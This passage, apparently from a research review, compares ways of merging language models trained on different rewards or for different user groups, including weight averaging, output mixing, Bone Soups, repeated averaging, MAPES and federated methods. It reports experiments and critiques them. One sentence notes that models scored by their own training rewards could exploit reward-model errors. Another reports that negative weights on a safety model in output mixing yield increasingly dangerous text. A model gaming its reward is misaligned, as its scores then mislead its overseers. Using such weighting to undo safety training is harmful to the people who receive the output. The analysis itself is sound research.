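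Neighbouring models also have similar scores, which limits how large an averaged model's error can be. Helpfulness scores ranged from −2.24 to 8.48 overall, but the models at weights 0.4 and 0.6 scored 2.42 and 4.47. All five averaged models scored between their neighbours, close to the midpoint. Picking one of the two neighbours at random would match that midpoint on average. At every weight, the averaged model fell short of it on at least one score, though by no more than 0.33 for helpfulness and 0.41 for harm. Differences this small may be noise, but they give no sign that averaging the weights works better than picking at random.

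Tsoi and Dönmez describe averaging the LoRA adapters "tensor by tensor", which suggests that they averaged the two factors separately instead of their products. The two methods would give similar results for neighbouring models with similar factors, but could give very different results for models from opposite ends.

### Measuring conflict before training

Tsoi and Dönmez tested two measures that take little compute and that a developer could use before any of this training to check whether two objectives conflict. The first is the conflict rate, the share of response pairs that the two objectives rank in opposite order. For the second, a reward model scores the reference model's answers to a set of prompts on both objectives, and the researchers calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. A low conflict rate and a high correlation should mean that one model can improve on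 both objectives.

The researchers paired helpfulness with each of several other objectives from two datasets. People scored the responses in HelpSteer, and GPT-4 scored those in UltraFeedback. The researchers then trained MODPO models at five or six preference weights and counted how often a model did better than the reference model on both objectives.

| Second objective | Correlation | Conflict rate | Weights at which both improved |
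|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer: correctness | 0.98 | 3% | All |
| HelpSteer: coherence | 0.91 | 7% | All |
| HelpSteer: complexity | 0.10 | 20% | Two of five |
| HelpSteer: longer answers | −0.16 | 23% | One of six |
| HelpSteer: shorter answers | 0.16 | 77% | None |
| UltraFeedback: honesty | 0.85 | 18% | None |
| UltraFeedback: instruction-following | 0.88 | 16% | None |
| UltraFeedback: truthfulness | 0.81 | 19% | None |

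The measures worked well on HelpSteer. On UltraFeedback, the high correlations suggested that the objectives would improve together, but every trained model scored worse than the reference model on the second objective.

The same measures could describe disagreement between people. If users who prefer blunt responses and users who prefer warm ones labelled pairs that differed only in style, their conflict rate would be close to 100%, higher than for any pair of objectives in the table. But Tsoi and Dönmez did not apply the measures to the helpfulness and harmlessness data on which they tested averaging, so their results do not show whether a high conflict rate predicts that averaging will fail. The pattern in the rewarded-soups experiments makes such a link plausible.

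### Reward models as judges

Much of the apparent conflict on UltraFeedback may have come from the models' long, repetitive answers. The models averaged up to 970 words per answer, compared with 234 for the reference model. For some models, 97% of answers repeated a four-word sequence, compared with 48% for the reference model.

Tsoi and Dönmez generated the answers again from the same models, adding a repetition penalty, and the answers became roughly half as long. Scores on HelpSteer hardly changed, but on UltraFeedback scores on both objectives rose by 0.10 to 0.15. For honesty and instruction-following, the mean scores on both objectives were now above the reference model's at every weight, while truthfulness scores stayed below the reference model's.

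They are cautious about the cause because the penalty changes wording and content as well as length, and the same reward model judged both sets of answers. That model may be biased against repetition, or the new answers may really be better. An independent judge would have to settle this. In either case, changing how the models generated text removed much of a conflict that had seemed to come from the objectives themselves.

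Tsoi and Dönmez did not repeat the length check for the averaged model, so its higher helpfulness score at a weight of 0.9 could reflect better answers or merely a different length. The scoring models were also trained on the same family of datasets as the models they scored.

Length was less of a problem for Rame and colleagues, who limited answers to between 16 and 32 tokens during training. However, they scored the models with the same rewards used to train them, so a model that had learned to exploit a reward model's errors would still score higher for doing so. Their language experiments also started from nearly the same LLaMA-7B model as Tsoi and Dönmez's averaging test, and that model is weak by current standards. Because the starting models were so similar, agreement between the two studies is less informative than agreement between tests on unrelated models would be.

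### How much direct training varies

A second direct run with a different random seed would show how large a gap to expect by chance. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) included such runs, but it geometrically pooled the ingredient models' next-token probabilities instead of averaging their weights. Its experiment therefore tests the theoretical target that direct training and weight averaging are both supposed to approach.

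Most of the tests used a 0.6-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-0.6B. One test combined a model trained to solve mathematics problems correctly with one trained on response length. The pooled model's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's, and its average length was within 15 tokens. The best single ingredient model could differ from the directly trained model by 10 points or 88 tokens. Across many combined rewards, the pooled models' errors were often about as large as the difference between two direct training runs. These results support the theory at small scale but leave open how well averaged weights reproduce the pooled model.

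The experiment also showed that pooling moves a model less far from the reference model than direct training does. Some training methods, including the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), discard the scale of the reward, so a model trained directly on an average of several rewards moves about as far as a model trained on only one. With pooling, implicit rewards that have little to do with each other partly cancel. If they are uncorrelated and equally large, the average of two is 71% as large as either, and the average of four is half as large as any one of them. Hamidieh and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the pooled implicit reward by a constant.

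Averaged weights should have the same shortfall when the updates are small, so part of a measured gap may come from a compromise that has the right balance but is too weak. A developer could test this by scaling up the averaged update vector before deciding that a new training run is needed.

In *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, McClendon (2026) trained two specialists from Qwen3-8B, one on easier tasks and one on harder tasks from AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model operates simulated apps. A model trained on both sets completed 16.1% of 168 test tasks, and two merged models completed 14.3% and 15.5%. The differences were not statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the jointly trained model ran from 10.7% to 21.4%, so the test could easily have missed a real drop in performance from merging.

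The results were clearer when unfinished tasks received partial credit. The jointly trained model scored 0.54 and the harder-task specialist 0.52, while the merged models scored 0.45 and 0.46. McClendon warns against concluding that merging failed, because each model came from a single run and the models rank differently on the two measures. The merging methods were more elaborate than a plain average, though McClendon argues that they behaved much like one here. The specialists' update vectors were almost at right angles (cosine at most 0.10), so they had little in common but did not point in opposite directions, as the updates of opposed users might.

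## Experiments comparing weight averaging with other ways of combining models

A developer who has trained a separate model for each reward can combine the models' predictions instead of averaging their weights, or can train and merge the models in ways that should make the merged model better. The experiments below test these methods on objectives such as helpfulness and factuality, but none combines models trained for people who want opposite answers.

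### Mixing outputs

Output mixing runs every ingredient model on the same text and combines their predictions before choosing each token. Shi and colleagues choose the token $s$ with the highest value of

$$\prod_i \pi_i(s \mid x, y_{<t})^{\mu_i}$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{<t}$ is the response so far. This is geometric pooling of the next-token probabilities, except that it always takes the most probable token instead of sampling. Like the balanced answer in the earlier example, a token can win even if no model ranks it first.

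The method uses only the models' predictions, so it works even when their internal units don't match. The models need the same tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, but they can differ in size and architecture. Shi and colleagues combined two 13-billion-parameter models with a 7-billion-parameter one, which weight averaging could not do. The drawback is that combining three models requires keeping all three in memory and computing three sets of predictions for every token. If the models are LoRA corrections to one model, the developer can store the large shared weights once, but still has to compute three sets of predictions.

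Shi and colleagues also prove a bound for ingredients that are not fully optimized. Suppose each ingredient's log-probability for every response is within ε of the ideal one, and the reference model's KL divergence from each actual and ideal ingredient is at most $C$. The geometric pool of whole responses then loses at most $2e^C\varepsilon$ relative to the best policy. The log-probability condition is hard to meet because it applies even to rare responses. The bound doesn't cover the loss from choosing one token at a time.

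One study compared output mixing with plain weight averaging and direct training, using reward models as judges. For Reddit summaries by LLaMA-2 7B, output mixing generally did better than both. For a general assistant built from the same model, it beat averaging on every pair of rewards, but direct training was better at balancing harmlessness and humour. Direct training with MODPO also did slightly better than output mixing in a test of helpfulness and safety with Alpaca-7B.

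Their best-known result comes from combining three assistant models with equal preference weights. Output mixing raised the mean reward from 0.39 to 0.44, a 12.8% improvement. The last two rows of the table use the separate specialists' scores.

| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Humour | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output mixing | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Averaged weights | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
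| One specialist chosen at random | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Humour specialist alone | −0.11 | 0.45 | 1.64 | 0.66 |

The averaged model scored below the random choice on harmlessness and humour, contrary to the first working hypothesis of Rame and colleagues. Output mixing scored below the random choice on helpfulness. The humour specialist had a higher mean score than the averaged model or output mixing, but it may not have been much use. For example, when a user asked what two-factor authentication was, it responded with a question about what the user meant by the term.

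These scores leave out the KL penalty, which is part of the objective that geometric pooling maximises, so a combination that stays closer to the reference model gets no credit for it. Shi and colleagues could not measure the penalty directly because their rule does not sample from a distribution, so they gave example answers instead. The three-reward test also had no directly trained model for comparison.

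The same preference weights gave the objectives different influence under the two methods. At all ten mixed weightings that Shi and colleagues tried, output mixing scored higher on harmlessness and humour, and averaging scored higher on helpfulness. Averaging had the higher weighted score at three of the ten weightings, all with at least 0.4 of the weight on helpfulness. But the difference in balance does not explain the whole gap between the methods. Output mixing with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 had a mean score of 0.50 and matched the helpfulness score of 0.49 from the model averaged with equal weights.

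Output mixing also works with negative weights, which could represent a user who dislikes a quality. When Shi and colleagues gave the harmlessness model a weight of −2 or lower, averaging produced a single repeated word, while output mixing still produced coherent text. That text was increasingly dangerous, so anyone who can set the weights freely can use a model trained for safety to produce harmful answers.

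Because the rule always takes the top token, two groups who disagree cannot take turns at getting their preferred style on the same prompt.

### Training ingredients on mixed rewards

Specialists may be poor ingredients because each one ignores every other reward. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, train each ingredient on a mixture instead. With two rewards, the procedure is as follows:

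1. Choose a main share $b$ between 0.5 and 1.
2. Train the first ingredient on $b\,r_1 + (1-b)\,r_2$ and the second on $(1-b)\,r_1 + b\,r_2$.
3. For a preference weight μ on $r_1$, average the weights with a mixing coefficient on the first ingredient of

$$\lambda = \frac{\mu-(1-b)}{2b-1}$$

With this λ, the weighted average of the two mixtures' shares of $r_1$ equals μ. If $b$ is 0.6, equal preference weights give λ = 0.5, and μ = 0.6 gives λ = 1, which is the first ingredient alone. For a user who cares only about $r_1$ (μ = 1), the coefficients are 3 and −2, which place the model well outside the line segment between the ingredients. With more rewards, matching the shares to the preference weights requires solving a system of linear equations.

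Xie and colleagues illustrate the idea with two rewards that depend on two weights:

$$r_1 = -(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2, \qquad r_2 = -(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$$

At equal preference weights, the best compromise is (2, −0.6), with a weighted sum of −2.60. An even average of the specialists gives (2, 0), with a weighted sum of −3.50. With $b$ = 0.6, the mixed ingredients average to about (2, −0.58), and their weighted sum is within 0.001 of the best.

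However, a better λ would recover most of the loss without new ingredients. Putting about 71% of the weight on the second specialist gives −2.86. Mixed ingredients can also do worse for users at the extremes. In this example, someone who cares only about $r_1$ would get the model at (1, 0.06) and a loss of 0.87, while the first specialist would give them no loss.

The experiments used LLaMA-2 7B for the assistant and summary tasks and T5-large, a smaller and older model, for answering questions from supplied texts. Xie and colleagues chose $b$ from 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 by running a fifth of the training for each value and comparing hypervolumes. Higher values in the table are better.

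| Hypervolume | Averaged specialists | Output mixing | Bone Soups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness and humour | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Summaries: faithfulness and preference | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |
| Answers: factuality and relevance | 0.28 | – | 0.35 |
| Answers: completeness and relevance | 0.82 | – | 0.86 |
| Answers: factuality and completeness | 0.17 | – | 0.20 |

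Output mixing barely differed from averaging here, and did worse on helpfulness and humour. Shi and colleagues had found clear gains on the same kind of task with the same base model, so the advantage of output mixing may depend on how the individual models turned out after training. On summaries, a method that trains one model to follow reward scores written in the prompt had a hypervolume of 1.23, higher than that of Bone Soups, but it followed changes in the requested balance less reliably.

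Direct training had lower hypervolumes than Bone Soups on all three pairs of question-answering rewards, but its fronts contained only two or three models, compared with about ten for the merging methods. A front with few points covers less area even if each point is excellent. In a plot of all three question-answering rewards, Bone Soups did best, followed by direct training and then averaged specialists.

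Xie and colleagues also tried eight other random mixtures of the three rewards, and all of them outranked averaged specialists on every pair. Training on some mixture therefore seems to matter more than which mixture is used. But when they used the preference weights as the averaging weights (λ = μ) for the models trained on mixtures, much of the benefit disappeared, and on factuality and completeness the result was worse than averaging specialists. These models are already trained on a compromise between the rewards, so averaging them with the preference weights moves the result too far towards the middle.

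Better training probably also contributed. The model trained on factuality alone moved away from its reference model so abruptly that training had to stop early. Mixing in other rewards made training steadier and produced higher factuality scores. This contradicts the toy example, in which a specialist is always best at its own reward. Xie and colleagues also move the merged model further from the reference model, by a factor chosen on validation data. This step could improve ordinary averages too, since averaging tends to leave models too close to the reference model.

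Reward models scored nearly all of these results. GPT-4's evaluations also favoured Bone Soups on factuality and relevance, but Xie and colleagues acknowledge that no people evaluated the answers. If the two rewards represented different groups of users, the method would train each ingredient model to serve both groups, but unequally. That seems well suited to finding a compromise, but a developer would need both groups' rewards before starting, whereas ordinary averaging can add a model trained for a new group at any time.

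### Averaging repeatedly during training

Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, keep the separately trained models from drifting far apart by averaging them several times during training. They train one copy of the reference model on each reward for $m$ steps, average the weights, and restart every copy from the average, repeating this until step $T$. Averaging only once, at the end ($m = T$), gives rewarded soups. Averaging after every step ($m = 1$) gives direct training on the weighted sum of the rewards, because under plain gradient descent the average of the separate steps equals one step on that sum.

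The earlier example of Ines and Omar, who disagree about tone and length, shows what happens in between. The table shows where training settles with a fixed learning rate of 0.05.

| Steps between averages | Tone | Length | Each user's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.80 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.28 | −0.83 |
| 20 | 0.53 | 0.47 | −1.16 |
| One average after full training | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.25 |

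With frequent averaging, the user who cares more about a weight pulls it further in each round, so the result stays close to the best compromise. If the copies train long enough between averages, each reaches its own optimum, and the average no longer reflects how much each user cares about each weight.

Ghari and colleagues prove that the method converges under strong assumptions. Each reward's loss must be smooth, with gradients that change at a rate of at most $L$, and strongly convex, with a curvature of at least $c$ everywhere. No gradient may be longer than $G$. If the preference weights are equal, every copy trains in every round and the learning rate falls in proportion to 1/t, the final loss exceeds the best possible one by at most

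$$\frac{4L\big(3L\Delta^*+4(m-1)^2G^2\big)}{c^2(\gamma+T)}+\frac{\gamma L}{2(\gamma+T)}\,\|\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}-\theta^*\|^2$$

Here θ* is the best shared model, and $\Delta^*$ is how much higher the average loss is under that model than if each reward had its own best model. The value of γ is $\max(8L/c, m) - 1$. For a fixed $m$, the bound shrinks towards zero as training continues. If the models are averaged only once, at the end of training, $m$ equals $T$, so the bound grows with longer training and gives no useful guarantee. The bound is also looser when users' preferences conflict more, because $\Delta^*$ is then larger.

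Ghari and colleagues acknowledge that language models do not have convex losses. A strongly convex loss also has unbounded gradients unless the weights stay within a limited region. The theorem is therefore most useful for explaining why averaging more often might help. Its proof closely follows one for federated averaging, in which separate devices train copies of a model on their own data and a server regularly averages the copies.

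The experiments covered three tasks: designing molecules, designing DNA sequences and summarising Reddit posts. Each task had three equally weighted objectives. The summarisation experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and averaged the models' weights every 40 steps over 160 training steps.

| Average score | Direct training | Averaged specialists | Repeated averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecules | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
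| DNA sequences | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
| Summaries | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Summarization is the only task close to an assistant's work, and the gain over averaging once was 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. For that task, Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of mixing coefficients for both merging methods and kept the one with the highest average reward. Direct training had no such selection, so its lower score is hard to interpret. The average scores for molecules and DNA include only outputs that no other output from the same model beat on every objective, so they describe the best outputs rather than typical ones.

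A higher average reward did not always mean more even rewards. Ghari and colleagues divided each output's mean reward by the spread of its rewards across the three objectives, so a higher value means a more even result. Repeated averaging had the best value of the three methods for summaries, 4.91 against 4.59 for averaging once, but the worst for molecules, 3.59 against 4.27. If each objective represented a different group's preferences, a developer would want to know which groups had gained.

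### Merging parameter by parameter

Plain averaging applies the same coefficient to all of a model's weights. *MAPES* (Kim and Lee, 2026) instead sets each parameter separately, as part of a longer training pipeline. Kim and Lee assigned each response pair in UltraFeedback to the value on which the two responses differed most, out of the dataset's four (instruction-following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness). They then used DPO to train one LoRA expert per value, each on 5,457 pairs.

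To merge the experts, they estimate a preference direction for each value from 128 pairs. For each parameter, this direction indicates whether a small increase would make the preferred responses more likely relative to the rejected ones. The merge then has three steps:

1. Keep the largest 20% of each expert's changes and set the rest to zero.
2. For each parameter, add up the experts' remaining changes. If the total is positive, discard the negative changes, and if it is negative, discard the positive ones.
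3. Average the surviving changes, giving up to twice as much weight to an expert whose change agrees with its own preference direction.

Suppose three experts change a parameter by 0.4, 0.2 and −0.1, and the first step keeps all three changes. Their total is positive, so the merge discards the negative change. If the second expert's change has the strongest agreement with its preference direction and the first expert's has none, the second gets a weight of 2 and the first a weight of 1. The merged change is then 0.27, compared with 0.17 for a plain average of all three.

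After merging, Kim and Lee train the model further with DPO and penalise it for diverging from the average of the experts' logits. Averaging logits is equivalent to taking the normalised geometric mean of the experts' next-token probabilities, so this stage partly distils a mixture of the experts' outputs into a single model. Kim and Lee tested the pipeline on four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over five benchmarks.

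| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 41.2 |
| DPO on all the pairs | 42.3 |
| MODPO, with equal weights on the objectives | 42.7 |
| Plain average of the experts, no further training | 46.4 |
| MAPES merge, no further training | 35.7 |
| MAPES merge, then DPO only | 46.4 |
| MAPES without preference directions, then the full last stage | 47.3 |
| Full MAPES | 49.0 |

The full pipeline beat plain averaging by 2.7 points here and by 1.7 to 4.2 points across the four models. But the new merge rule alone did far worse than plain averaging and worse than even the starting model. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, fell from 29.8% to 0.3%. Kim and Lee attribute the collapse to combining parameters from different training runs, but plain averaging combined the same runs without a collapse.

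Most of the recovery came from the training after the merge. A fair test of the merge rule would give a plain average the same final training. The closest experiment replaces the new rule with task arithmetic, which adds the experts' update vectors. That version scored 46.4 after the full last stage, so the new rule seems to provide a better starting point for further training, even though it produces a poor model without that training.

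Plain averaging did surprisingly well in these tests, beating both DPO on the pooled data and MODPO on all four models with only three quarters as many training steps. However, the values did not conflict much. The preference directions had an average cosine of 0.51, so a small change that improved one value tended to improve the others. The training pool also contains 576 of the 817 questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark. This overlap affects all the trained models, and MAPES scored similarly on the questions outside the pool.

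The second merging step would be a serious problem for people with opposed preferences. It has no preference weights and works like a vote on each parameter, in which larger changes count for more and the losing side has no effect on the result. A group whose training produced smaller changes could lose its influence on every parameter where it disagreed with the others. Kim and Lee prove some properties of the rule for single parameters, such as that the preference directions never reverse the outcome of the vote, but they do not claim that it always improves on an equal weighting.

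### What each method requires

The methods also differ in what a developer can still change after training. In the table, $N$ is the number of rewards or values.

| Method | What must be trained | What must be stored | Can λ change afterwards? | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct training | One model for each choice of preference weights | One model per choice | No | Best policy for the weighted sum, if training reaches it |
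| Plain averaging | $N$ specialists | $N$ specialists to keep λ adjustable, but one model to answer | Yes | Close to the geometric pool if the updates are small |
| Output mixing | $N$ specialists | $N$ specialists, all in use for every answer | Yes, even for each request | Bounded loss for whole-response pooling, if every specialist is near its optimum |
| Bone Soups | $N$ models on mixed rewards, plus short trials to choose the mixture | $N$ models to keep λ adjustable, but one to answer | Yes | None for language models |
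| Repeated averaging | $N$ copies, averaged at intervals | One model | Only in the last average, if the developer keeps the final copies | Convergence if the losses are smooth and strongly convex, with bounded gradients |
| MAPES | $N$ experts, then the merged model | One model | No, the merge has no adjustable λ | None overall, only properties of single parameters |

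## Evidence from human raters and simulated users

Nearly all the experiments described so far used reward models for evaluation. When Jang and colleagues tested Personalized Soups in 2023, they also asked people to compare averaged models with models produced by a form of direct training. The models are weak by current standards, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the study shows what a human test of averaging involves and where this one fell short.

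### Personalized Soups

Jang and colleagues started with Tulu-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B tuned to follow instructions. For each of the six preferences, a larger model wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4, in place of human annotators, picked the response in each pair that fitted the preference better. They trained a reward model on these choices and on comparisons with neutral and unsuitable responses, then used PPO to train one ingredient model for each preference.

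The main baseline was prompted multi-objective training, in which one model serves all eight simulated users. Each training prompt states a user's three preferences, and the reward is the average of the three corresponding scores. This amounts to training directly on an equally weighted sum, except that one model has to learn eight different sums. A simpler baseline, multitask training, trains one model to imitate the responses GPT-4 chose.

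For each of 50 open-ended prompts and each simulated user, a judge compared two methods' answers on each of the user's three preferences, and the method that won on more preferences won the comparison. An answer that was slightly simpler and slightly shorter could therefore beat one that was much friendlier. GPT-4 made 400 comparisons for each pair of methods, and 24 crowdworkers made 240. The table shows each method's mean win rate against the other five, excluding ties.

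| Method | GPT-4 as judge | Human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights | 55.23% | 55.29% |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.49% | 58.70% |
| Multitask training | 52.99% | 52.20% |
| Preferences stated in the prompt, no further training | 51.68% | 44.74% |
| Ordinary training on general preferences | 43.57% | 46.71% |
| Starting model | 44.04% | 42.36% |

Averaging ranked first when GPT-4 was the judge, but prompted multi-objective training ranked first with human raters. In direct comparisons between the two methods, averaging won 174 times and lost 154 times with GPT-4 as judge, and won 67, lost 86 and tied 87 with human raters. Either result could easily be due to chance, especially since the same prompts recur for all eight users, so the experiment does not establish which method is better. Still, the disagreement between GPT-4 and the human raters is a reason not to rely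 on GPT-4 alone, particularly when it also labelled the training data.

The paper's human win rates do not match its counts of wins and losses for several pairs of methods. Recalculating the means from the counts gives 57.5% for multitask training, 57.2% for prompted multi-objective training and 54.2% for averaging, which would put averaging third. The win rates and counts do match for the comparison between averaging and prompted multi-objective training.

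Jang and colleagues also used the 50 test prompts to select the version of each policy with the highest average reward. This probably inflates the results of all the methods that used reinforcement learning. The effect may be largest when GPT-4 is the judge, because the reward model learned from GPT-4's choices.

The human raters' results varied between simulated users. For the two users who wanted informative, unfriendly answers, averaging won 5 comparisons and lost 19. For the other six, it won 62 and lost 67. With only 30 judgments per user, this difference could be noise, but if it is real, an overall win rate would not show it.

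Some of the averaged models' answers were bad. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the model for someone who wanted a simple, informative and sarcastic answer responded with two plain sentences and no sarcasm. The model for someone who wanted a simple, concise and friendly answer output "Don't be a herhang goiter, just eat the banana!"

Averaging had a clearer practical advantage when Jang and colleagues added two new manners, sassy and sarcastic, which doubled the number of simulated users to 16. Averaging required training only two more ingredient models, whereas prompted multi-objective training had to start again with all 16 combinations. GPT-4 preferred the averaged models in 59.06% of the comparisons that were not ties. Jang and colleagues report no human judgments for this test.

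Each average combined the compatible tastes of one imagined person, so these results don't show whether averaging can produce a compromise between people whose preferences conflict. The crowdworkers judged how well answers fit a stated preference, so the results also don't show whether the crowdworkers themselves would have wanted those answers.

Averaging the concise and informative models, two of the six ingredient models, and having raters judge the result against each preference would have been a first test of conflict. However, exactly opposed preferences make a poor test. If one user's reward is always the negative of the other's, the equally weighted sum is zero for every response, and the best shared policy under a KL penalty is the reference model. Averaging two small, opposite updates also gives roughly the reference model, so weight averaging would match direct training on the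 summed reward without finding a compromise. A more informative test would use people who disagree about the best answer but both accept some of the others.

### Federated learning with groups

Federated learning resembles real groups more closely. Several clients, such as hospitals, companies or phones, each train on their own private data, and a server combines what they send back. Papers in this field often describe their methods as "aggregating preferences", whether the clients send weights or only rewards.

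*PluralLLM* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) averages the weights of small networks that predict survey answers. Given a few questions and a group's answers to them, the network predicts how that group would answer another question. The groups come from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys. Each training group improves its own copy of the network, and a server averages the copies in proportion to the size of each group's dataset. After 1,300 rounds, the averaged network scored about 4% better than a centrally trained one at predicting the answers of groups that had not taken part in training.

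Srewa and colleagues also report that the averaged network converged 46% sooner, after 634 rounds instead of 1,180 passes through the training groups. But each round included six passes of local training, so the averaged network may well have needed more computation in total.

This success is weak evidence about shared assistants. The predictor is given examples of a group's answers before it makes a prediction, so the same weights can produce opposite predictions for two groups with opposite views. The clients all train it to infer a group's opinions from examples, so it can succeed for one client without failing another. An assistant that has to give two groups the same answer cannot avoid their conflict this way.

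The paper does not report a score for the worst-served group. It uses a fairness index instead:

$$\mathrm{FI} = \frac{1}{1+(\sigma/m)^2}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the groups' scores and σ is their standard deviation. The index was close to its maximum of 1 for both the averaged and the centrally trained network, but it is not very sensitive. If half the groups scored 0.9 and the other half 0.7, it would still be about 0.985. It would be exactly 1 if the network served every group equally badly.

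The same researchers later used these predictors to train a language model, Gemma-2B-it, but there the server combines rewards (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025, *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*). Each country is treated as a group. The model answers survey questions as a typical group might, each country's predictor scores the answer, and the server turns the scores into one reward. The table shows results for ranking the possible answers to a question, with a reward that gives more credit for getting the top places right.

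| How the server combines the rewards | Mean score | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| More weight for countries with low past scores | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Lowest country's reward only | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Highest country's reward only | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The paper recommends the second rule and reports that it has the highest worst-group score, about 0.61. In the results table, however, 0.61 is the mean over countries, and the worst-served country did slightly better with a plain average. If the countries' predicted answers conflicted sharply, one would expect rules this different in principle to produce larger differences in the last column. Srewa and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between groups may be relatively easy to achieve with this survey data, and suggest testing cases with stronger conflict.

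The experiments in *APPA* also combine rewards. For ranking answers by US demographic groups with Llama-3.2-3B, Srewa and colleagues' adaptive rule had a much higher mean score than the max-min rule (0.499 versus 0.434) and only a slightly lower score for the worst-served group (0.285 versus 0.294).

The same paper reports that fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on only the most common answer across countries lowered the worst-served country's ranking score from 0.434 to 0.329. The paper attributes this kind of loss to neglect of minorities, but the mean score fell by even more, from 0.461 to 0.339. The scores may have fallen simply because learning only the most common answer is poor preparation for ranking all the answers.

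### Shared weights and private adapters

Jiang and Sarkar (2026), in *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, average the weights of language models trained on separate preference data. They start from the standard federated method, which averages the weights repeatedly during training. Between averages, each client takes a few DPO steps on its own comparisons.

They argue that the standard method wrongly pushes everyone towards one policy. A doctor in intensive care and a casual user judging restaurant suggestions, for example, have different preferences that should not be "averaged away". They instead give each client a small LoRA adapter that the server never receives, while the server continues to average the shared weights.

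Their analysis measures how much the clients disagree by comparing the directions in which they would change the model. If $\mathcal{L}_i$ is client $i$'s loss and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average loss of all $N$ clients, the gradient diversity is

$$\kappa^2 = \frac1N\sum_i \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}-\nabla\mathcal{L}_i\|^2$$

At a fixed learning rate, the convergence bound for the standard method contains a term proportional to κ² that more rounds of training cannot remove. If the private adapters learn what is specific to each client, less disagreement should remain in the shared weights. But the adapters add another term to the bound, which grows when they are poorly trained. Larger adapters can represent more of a client's preferences but are harder to train in a few steps.

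Jiang and Sarkar tested the method on DistilGPT-2, which has only 82 million parameters, using five clients with 120 comparisons each. After 80 rounds, the clients' models picked the preferred response about 75% of the time for the worst-served client and about 85% for the best-served. The private adapters reduced the size of the remaining gradients, but accuracy was about the same as when the server averaged everything.

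This doesn't show that full averaging is good enough for people who disagree. The accuracy figures are for the same comparisons the clients trained on, and the clients are slices of existing datasets that may not hold opposed views. The private adapters also give each client its own policy, which avoids the problem of sharing one model.

Training a separate ingredient model for every person is also difficult because most people supply too few comparisons. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes methods that learn either a few features of each user or each user's weighting of a shared set of rewards, then adjust one model with a small adapter. These methods make personalisation practical with a handful of comparisons per user.

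Outside language models, *FedPref* (2025) simulates clients who put different weights on the same objectives. When these weights were drawn at random in one environment, FedProx, a variant of federated averaging, got a mean client reward of 31.2, compared with 37.27 for the best version of FedPref's method. Letting clients fine-tune their models after the server had combined them lowered the mean reward for methods that gave every client the same combined model.

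The paper suggests that the clients had reached a fragile compromise that benefited them all, and that leaving it made things worse because each client's own best model was too far away to reach by brief fine-tuning. This possibility is interesting for weight averaging, but it is only a conjecture. The rewards are also averages, so a client who did badly out of the compromise would be hard to spot.

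### Political models and developers' reasons for merging

*The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) describes two models trained for opposed political groups, LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT, and a third, DepolarizingGPT, which was fine-tuned separately rather than made by averaging the other two. The left-wing model learned from 34,434 passages, including articles from left-leaning magazines, book extracts and synthetic answers, and the right-wing model learned from similar material from the right. The author could not have averaged these two models for comparison, because they were trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which does not give customers the weights.

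*Prompts to Proxies* (2025) notes that, with enough data, developers can fine-tune a model for each community and combine the models by merging or federated averaging. Its method instead assembles a set of simulated people whose combined answers match those of a survey population. A limited search found no experiment that averaged language models trained for real countries, political groups or demographic groups and then asked members of each group how well the averaged model served them.

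Researchers mostly cite capability and reliability as reasons for averaging weights. According to *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024), merging is very common because it stabilizes training, makes models more robust, and combines expertise from different tasks. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* describes one method that repeatedly averages contributors' models to improve a shared base model, and another that averages models with different training histories to help them handle unfamiliar data. Cohere's Command A likewise combines specialist skills.

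Nearly all users benefit from these improvements, so achieving them is weak evidence about how averaging treats users who disagree. Research papers also don't cover everything companies do, and some developers may average weights to represent their users without describing it in a paper.

### How to test averaging directly

A direct test of weight averaging would start with people whose preferences conflict. One possible source is PRISM, a dataset that *PRISM-X* (2026) uses to study personalised fine-tuning with human and simulated users. PRISM covers 1,500 people in 75 countries. Each wrote a short description of how an AI system should behave, then talked to language models and rated the models' responses on a scale from 1 to 100 without seeing the numbers.

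However, recruiting different kinds of people does not guarantee informative comparisons. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that standard training methods learned differences in values from PRISM poorly because the responses people rated were too similar, even though they came from 21 models. A new study should therefore show participants responses chosen to contrast with each other, including some that might be acceptable second choices. Before training any models, the researchers should check on fresh comparisons that the groups disagree, since differences in nationality or party membership alone do not establish this.

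The researchers would then run the test as follows:

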